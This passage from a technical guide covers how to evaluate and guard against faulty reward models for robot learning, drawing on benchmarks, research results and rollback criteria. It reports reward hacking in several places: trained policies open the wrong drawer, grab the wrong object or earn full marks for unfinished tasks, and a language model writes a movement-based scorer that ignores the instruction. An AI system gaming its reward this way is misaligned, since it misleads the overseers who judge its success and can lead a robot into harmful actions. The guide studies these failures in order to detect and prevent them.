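| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

Very different mistakes can produce an error of 0.665. A model that scores five of six episodes correctly but gives the sixth, a complete failure, a 5 has an error of 4/6, or about 0.67. A model that is off by one on two-thirds of the episodes has the same error. The first model would teach a policy to fail in a particular way, while the second might do little damage, so builders should also count how many failures got a 4 or a 5.

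The overall figure also gives each of the benchmark's 23 data sources equal weight. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes but only about 4% of the result, the same as a source with 19 episodes. This matters because RoboArena is the only source whose failures came from real policies. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without the manufactured failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena barely changed, at 0.797 against 0.806. They conclude that a general reward model needs the wider variety of failures. But manufactured failures may mainly help a model score other manufactured failures, and the benchmark can't show which explanation is right.

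GPT-5 mini's second place also calls for some caution, because the model helped make the labels and the human reviewers read its explanation before accepting or rejecting each one.

### Newer results

By October 2026, other models had overtaken RoboReward. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) describes Flora-Rewarder, a 27-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA, and compares it with general models on three tests. The second column below shows the error on RoboRewardBench. The third shows a ranking correlation (1 is perfect) on the Robometer developers' unfamiliar recordings. The last shows the share of failure moments each model found in 40 episodes from an internal NVIDIA benchmark.

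| Model | Error | Ranking | Failure moments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 | 0.72 | 53.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | 0.64 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 | 0.63 | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | 0.63 | 0.3% |

Most of these general models are still less accurate than RoboReward 8B was in January. The best model depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra ranks whole attempts better than Flora-Rewarder does, but it didn't find any of the moments when an attempt failed.

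Published errors are hard to compare across papers. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports an error of 0.996 for RoboReward 8B on RoboArena, but the model's developers had reported 0.768. Further training on other robot data lowered the overall error but raised the RoboArena error slightly, to 1.018. Liang and colleagues object that the benchmark has only five labels and scores only the final frame, which they think favours larger models. A builder choosing between reward models should run them all on the same episodes with the same number of frames.

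### New robots and changed instructions

RoboRewardBench tests unfamiliar tasks but not unfamiliar robots, because every source in the test set also supplied training episodes. Even on these familiar sources, RoboReward 8B's error ranges from 0.10 on one to 1.39 on another, which shows a two-armed robot handling towels. To test the model on a new robot, a builder has to leave every recording of that robot out of training. Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing new camera positions, blocked views and cluttered backgrounds.

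In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) recorded 54 new attempts at 14 tasks on their own robot, and half of the attempts failed. One task was to hit the enter key on a keyboard, where the only sign of success was a small change on a screen. Robometer gave a success and a near miss almost the same score, and RoboReward scored the near miss as a success. On the ranking measure used above, Robometer reached 0.56 and RoboReward 0.43.

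A reward model can also score well by recognising competent movement and ignoring the instruction. To check for this, a builder can score every video against every instruction in a set. Only matching pairs should get high scores. In Memmel and colleagues' test, Robometer and RoboReward separated the matching pairs from the rest, but GVL and TOPReward, which use general models without reward training, did not.

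In one case the researchers gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to assign rewards for unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames, so any movement would have earned a reward. The researchers' method, D&A, uses three queries to separate describing the video from judging it. The first includes the instruction and lists the objects in the scene. The second describes what the robot did, without being given the instruction. The third works out what success would look like and scores the description against it.

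Swapping in a completely different task is an easy version of this test. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder version, changing only which drawer the instruction named. When the instruction asked for the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Builders should therefore change one detail of the instruction at a time, such as the object, its colour or its position. They should also reword the instruction without changing its meaning and check that the score stays the same.

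### Failures made by the policy in training

A reward model can pass all of these tests and still reward the mistakes that one policy makes. Luo and colleagues show how this happens with a simulated robot that has to open the middle drawer. Their policy, built for this task alone, initially succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in another 14%.

Robometer scored a random success from this policy higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer. Chance would be 50%. The overall figure was higher because most of the failures were attempts in which little happened, and those are easy to score.

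Training with a KL penalty makes the consequence predictable. As with DPO, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each behaviour by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to total 100%. The table below uses β = 0.5 for illustration and replaces each attempt's score with the average for its outcome.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | exp(score / 0.5) | Predicted share | Measured share |
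|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% | 48% |

The measured shares come from five training runs with Robometer's success score as the reward. Success and wrong-drawer failures both rose by more than ten percentage points, because Robometer scored them well above the overall average of 0.32. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success by 14 points and left wrong-drawer failures nearly unchanged. With RoboReward 8B as the reward, success rose by 6 points and wrong-drawer failures by 12.

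A builder who checked only the reward model's accuracy and the policy's success rate would have approved both reward models. Luo and colleagues propose another check, which needs only attempts by the untrained policy:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

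In the drawer task, they could replace any attempt. In a second task, stacking a red cube on a block, the starting policy chose between two cubes by their position, so a wrong stack could only replace a correct one. The researchers predicted before training that Robometer would encourage wrong stacks in one of three arrangements of the cubes. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, while in the other two they fell to zero.

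The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so people could label the videos by hand. The evidence covers two simulated tasks and one real one. A builder also has to know which kinds of failure to label, and a team could start identifying them by watching the failures that the reward model scores highest.

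### Improvement on a robot

The last test is whether training on the reward improves a policy. Lee and colleagues first tried this in simulation, on three tasks. They trained policies with DSRL, which chooses a frozen policy's starting noise, using rewards from several reward models of varying accuracy. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's final performance was 0.83. Accuracy is therefore useful for narrowing a list of candidates, although these were mostly versions of one model trained on the tasks they were tested on. Accuracy at ordering video frames may be a poorer guide, as TOPReward's result in Wu and colleagues' comparison suggests.

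In the simulation, policies also trained faster with a learned five-level score than with a learned pass-or-fail score. A continuous score did no better than the five-level score, which people find easier to apply consistently.

Each policy then trained on two tasks with a real arm, for 6,000 steps (at least 86 attempts) per task. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
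|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement of success | 75% | 90% |

Twenty trials are enough to show that training with RoboReward helped. If it had made no difference, a jump from 1 success in 20 to 10 in 20 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But twenty trials are too few to measure how close RoboReward comes to a human judge. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 10 and 15 successes would arise about one time in five. The 50% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. Two tasks on one arm also can't support a claim about robots in general, and trials of a finished policy don't measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

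Rising success doesn't rule out reward hacking either. Luo and colleagues took the drawer policies they had trained in simulation and ran them on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

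The Robometer policy opened the correct drawer more often than before, but it opened the wrong one almost three times as often.

### How robots exploit reward models

In other cases the policy doesn't improve at all. Memmel and colleagues used TOPReward to train π0 to put fruit in a bowl, but the policy kept picking up a toy ice cream cone instead of a banana. TOPReward gave both high scores, and the success rate was 10% before training and 5% after. With rewards from D&A, which scored the cone zero, the success rate reached 100% in about 90 minutes.

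Reward models also give full marks to attempts that only look finished. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper had slipped past the handle and the drawer was still closed. Its description of the video had the fingers closing on the handle and pulling. It also gave full marks when the gripper was still holding a toy monkey above the towel. Models trained on robot rewards make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), RoboReward 4B gave a 4 and RoboReward 8B gave a 5 when the correct score was 1.

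The hovering monkey example suggests how a policy could exploit a camera view. From above, a toy held over a towel can look the same as a toy lying on it, so a policy could collect the reward without letting go. This exploit remains a plausible risk, though the documented cases from 2026 mostly involve wrong objects and unfinished tasks. Adding a second camera would make it harder, and so would scoring the scene only after the gripper has opened and moved away.

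Ending an attempt when the reward model detects success can make these errors worse. Robometer's published training recipe does this once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On the drawer task, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with only 73% of successes.

### Countermeasures

The policy changes during training, so people need to keep labelling its new episodes, as Christiano and colleagues found in 2017. The most useful episodes to label are those the reward model scores highest, because its mistakes on them influence the policy most. If one in ten of these episodes is really a failure, a person who watches 30 has a 96% chance of finding at least one. Those labels can help train the next version of the reward model.

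A separate set of human scores should be kept for testing and never used in training. To collect them, people can score the policy on the same starting scenes after each round and record the type of every failure. The reward model's score is a poor substitute. In a second drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues compared training on Robometer with training on a completion signal. Robometer's average score rose by about 0.06 in both cases, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 4 points with Robometer training and fell by about 2 points with the completion signal.

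Using several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward 8B both scored attempts on the wrong drawer well above the average attempt, so averaging their scores would still have rewarded those attempts. Luo and colleagues did better with a different kind of model, a checker trained on the simulator's labels for this one task. Training the robot's policy on the checker's scores raised success without adding wrong-drawer failures.

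Limiting the policy's KL distance from its starting point slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures became more common at every checkpoint as the KL distance grew. Policies that learned this failure ended up about as far from the start as policies that didn't, so KL distance alone isn't enough to detect the problem.

In simulation, a builder can sometimes repair the reward directly. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looked like one in which nothing had happened. Policies trained on this reward opened the correct drawer on the real arm in 18.3% of trials and the wrong one in 10.8%. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever another object moved, failed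 because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. The new images would also hide some harm, such as the robot knocking over a glass that the instruction didn't mention, so the harm cost has to be computed from the original images.

### Testing harm detection

Suppose a harm detector catches 99% of harmful episodes and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If one episode in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 episodes would give these results:

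| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful episodes | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 harmless episodes | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. If every alarm lowers the reward, more than 90% of them penalise harmless behaviour, and the policy may learn to avoid whatever sets off the detector. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.1%.

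The same detector would work well as a filter for human reviewers, who could find 99 of the 100 harmful episodes by watching the 1,098 recordings it flags instead of all 100,000. If a second detector with the same error rates checked those alarms, about 91% of the ones it confirmed would be correct, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If both detectors mistook a handover for a collision, the second check wouldn't remove that false alarm.

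Current models are far from these figures. Flora-Rewarder divides an episode into half-second steps and labels each one normal, suboptimal or a failure. "Failure" covers both unsafe or destructive events and ordinary mistakes that ruin the task. Leng and colleagues report that it finds 53% of the failure steps but flags about 11% of normal steps. A harmless 30-second episode has 60 steps, so it would get six or seven false flags on average.

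Testing the detector takes far more harmful examples than ordinary recordings supply. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of harm, a team needs to test it on about 300 harmful examples with no misses, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. These examples have to come from the simulated collisions, built scenes and harm datasets described earlier, and the detector must not have trained on them. The team should also test each mechanism of harm separately, because a detector that catches 300 collisions may still miss burns.

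Even a good detector doesn't establish that the policy is safe. Showing that harm is rarer than 1 in 100,000 episodes takes the 300,000 harmless episodes mentioned earlier, by the same calculation with 0.99999 in place of 0.99. At 90 seconds per episode, including the reset, that test takes 7,500 robot-hours, or a month for ten robots running day and night. If one episode is harmful, the team needs about 474,000 episodes to support the same claim, or nearly 11,900 hours. The result also holds only for the conditions tested, so a test with no children present doesn't show whether the policy is safe around them.

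### Approving, pausing and rolling back

A team should agree on the limits that would trigger a rollback before training starts, when nobody is yet attached to the new policy. Rolling back means restoring the policy as well as the reward model, because the policy keeps the behavior it learned from faulty scores. The team therefore has to save both at every round, along with the recordings, so that the restored reward model can score the recordings again.

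| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Approve for training | The reward model has been compared with its rivals on the same unseen episodes, including a robot or room that it didn't train on |
| | Few failures score 4 or 5, and someone has watched those that do |
| | The score changes when the instruction names another object, and stays the same when only the wording changes |
| | On a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, no type of failure outscores the attempts it could replace |
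| | The harm detector has passed its own test for each mechanism, and the team knows its false alarm rate |
| Pause training | The reward rises but people's scores on the fixed scenes don't |
| | Any type of failure becomes more common, even if success is also rising |
| | Too many of the highest-scoring episodes turn out to be failures |
| | Someone changes the robot, the cameras or the kind of task |
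| Roll back | People confirm that the policy has learned a behaviour because the reward model overrated it |
| | The harm detector missed a serious injury or near miss, in which case the robot also stops work |
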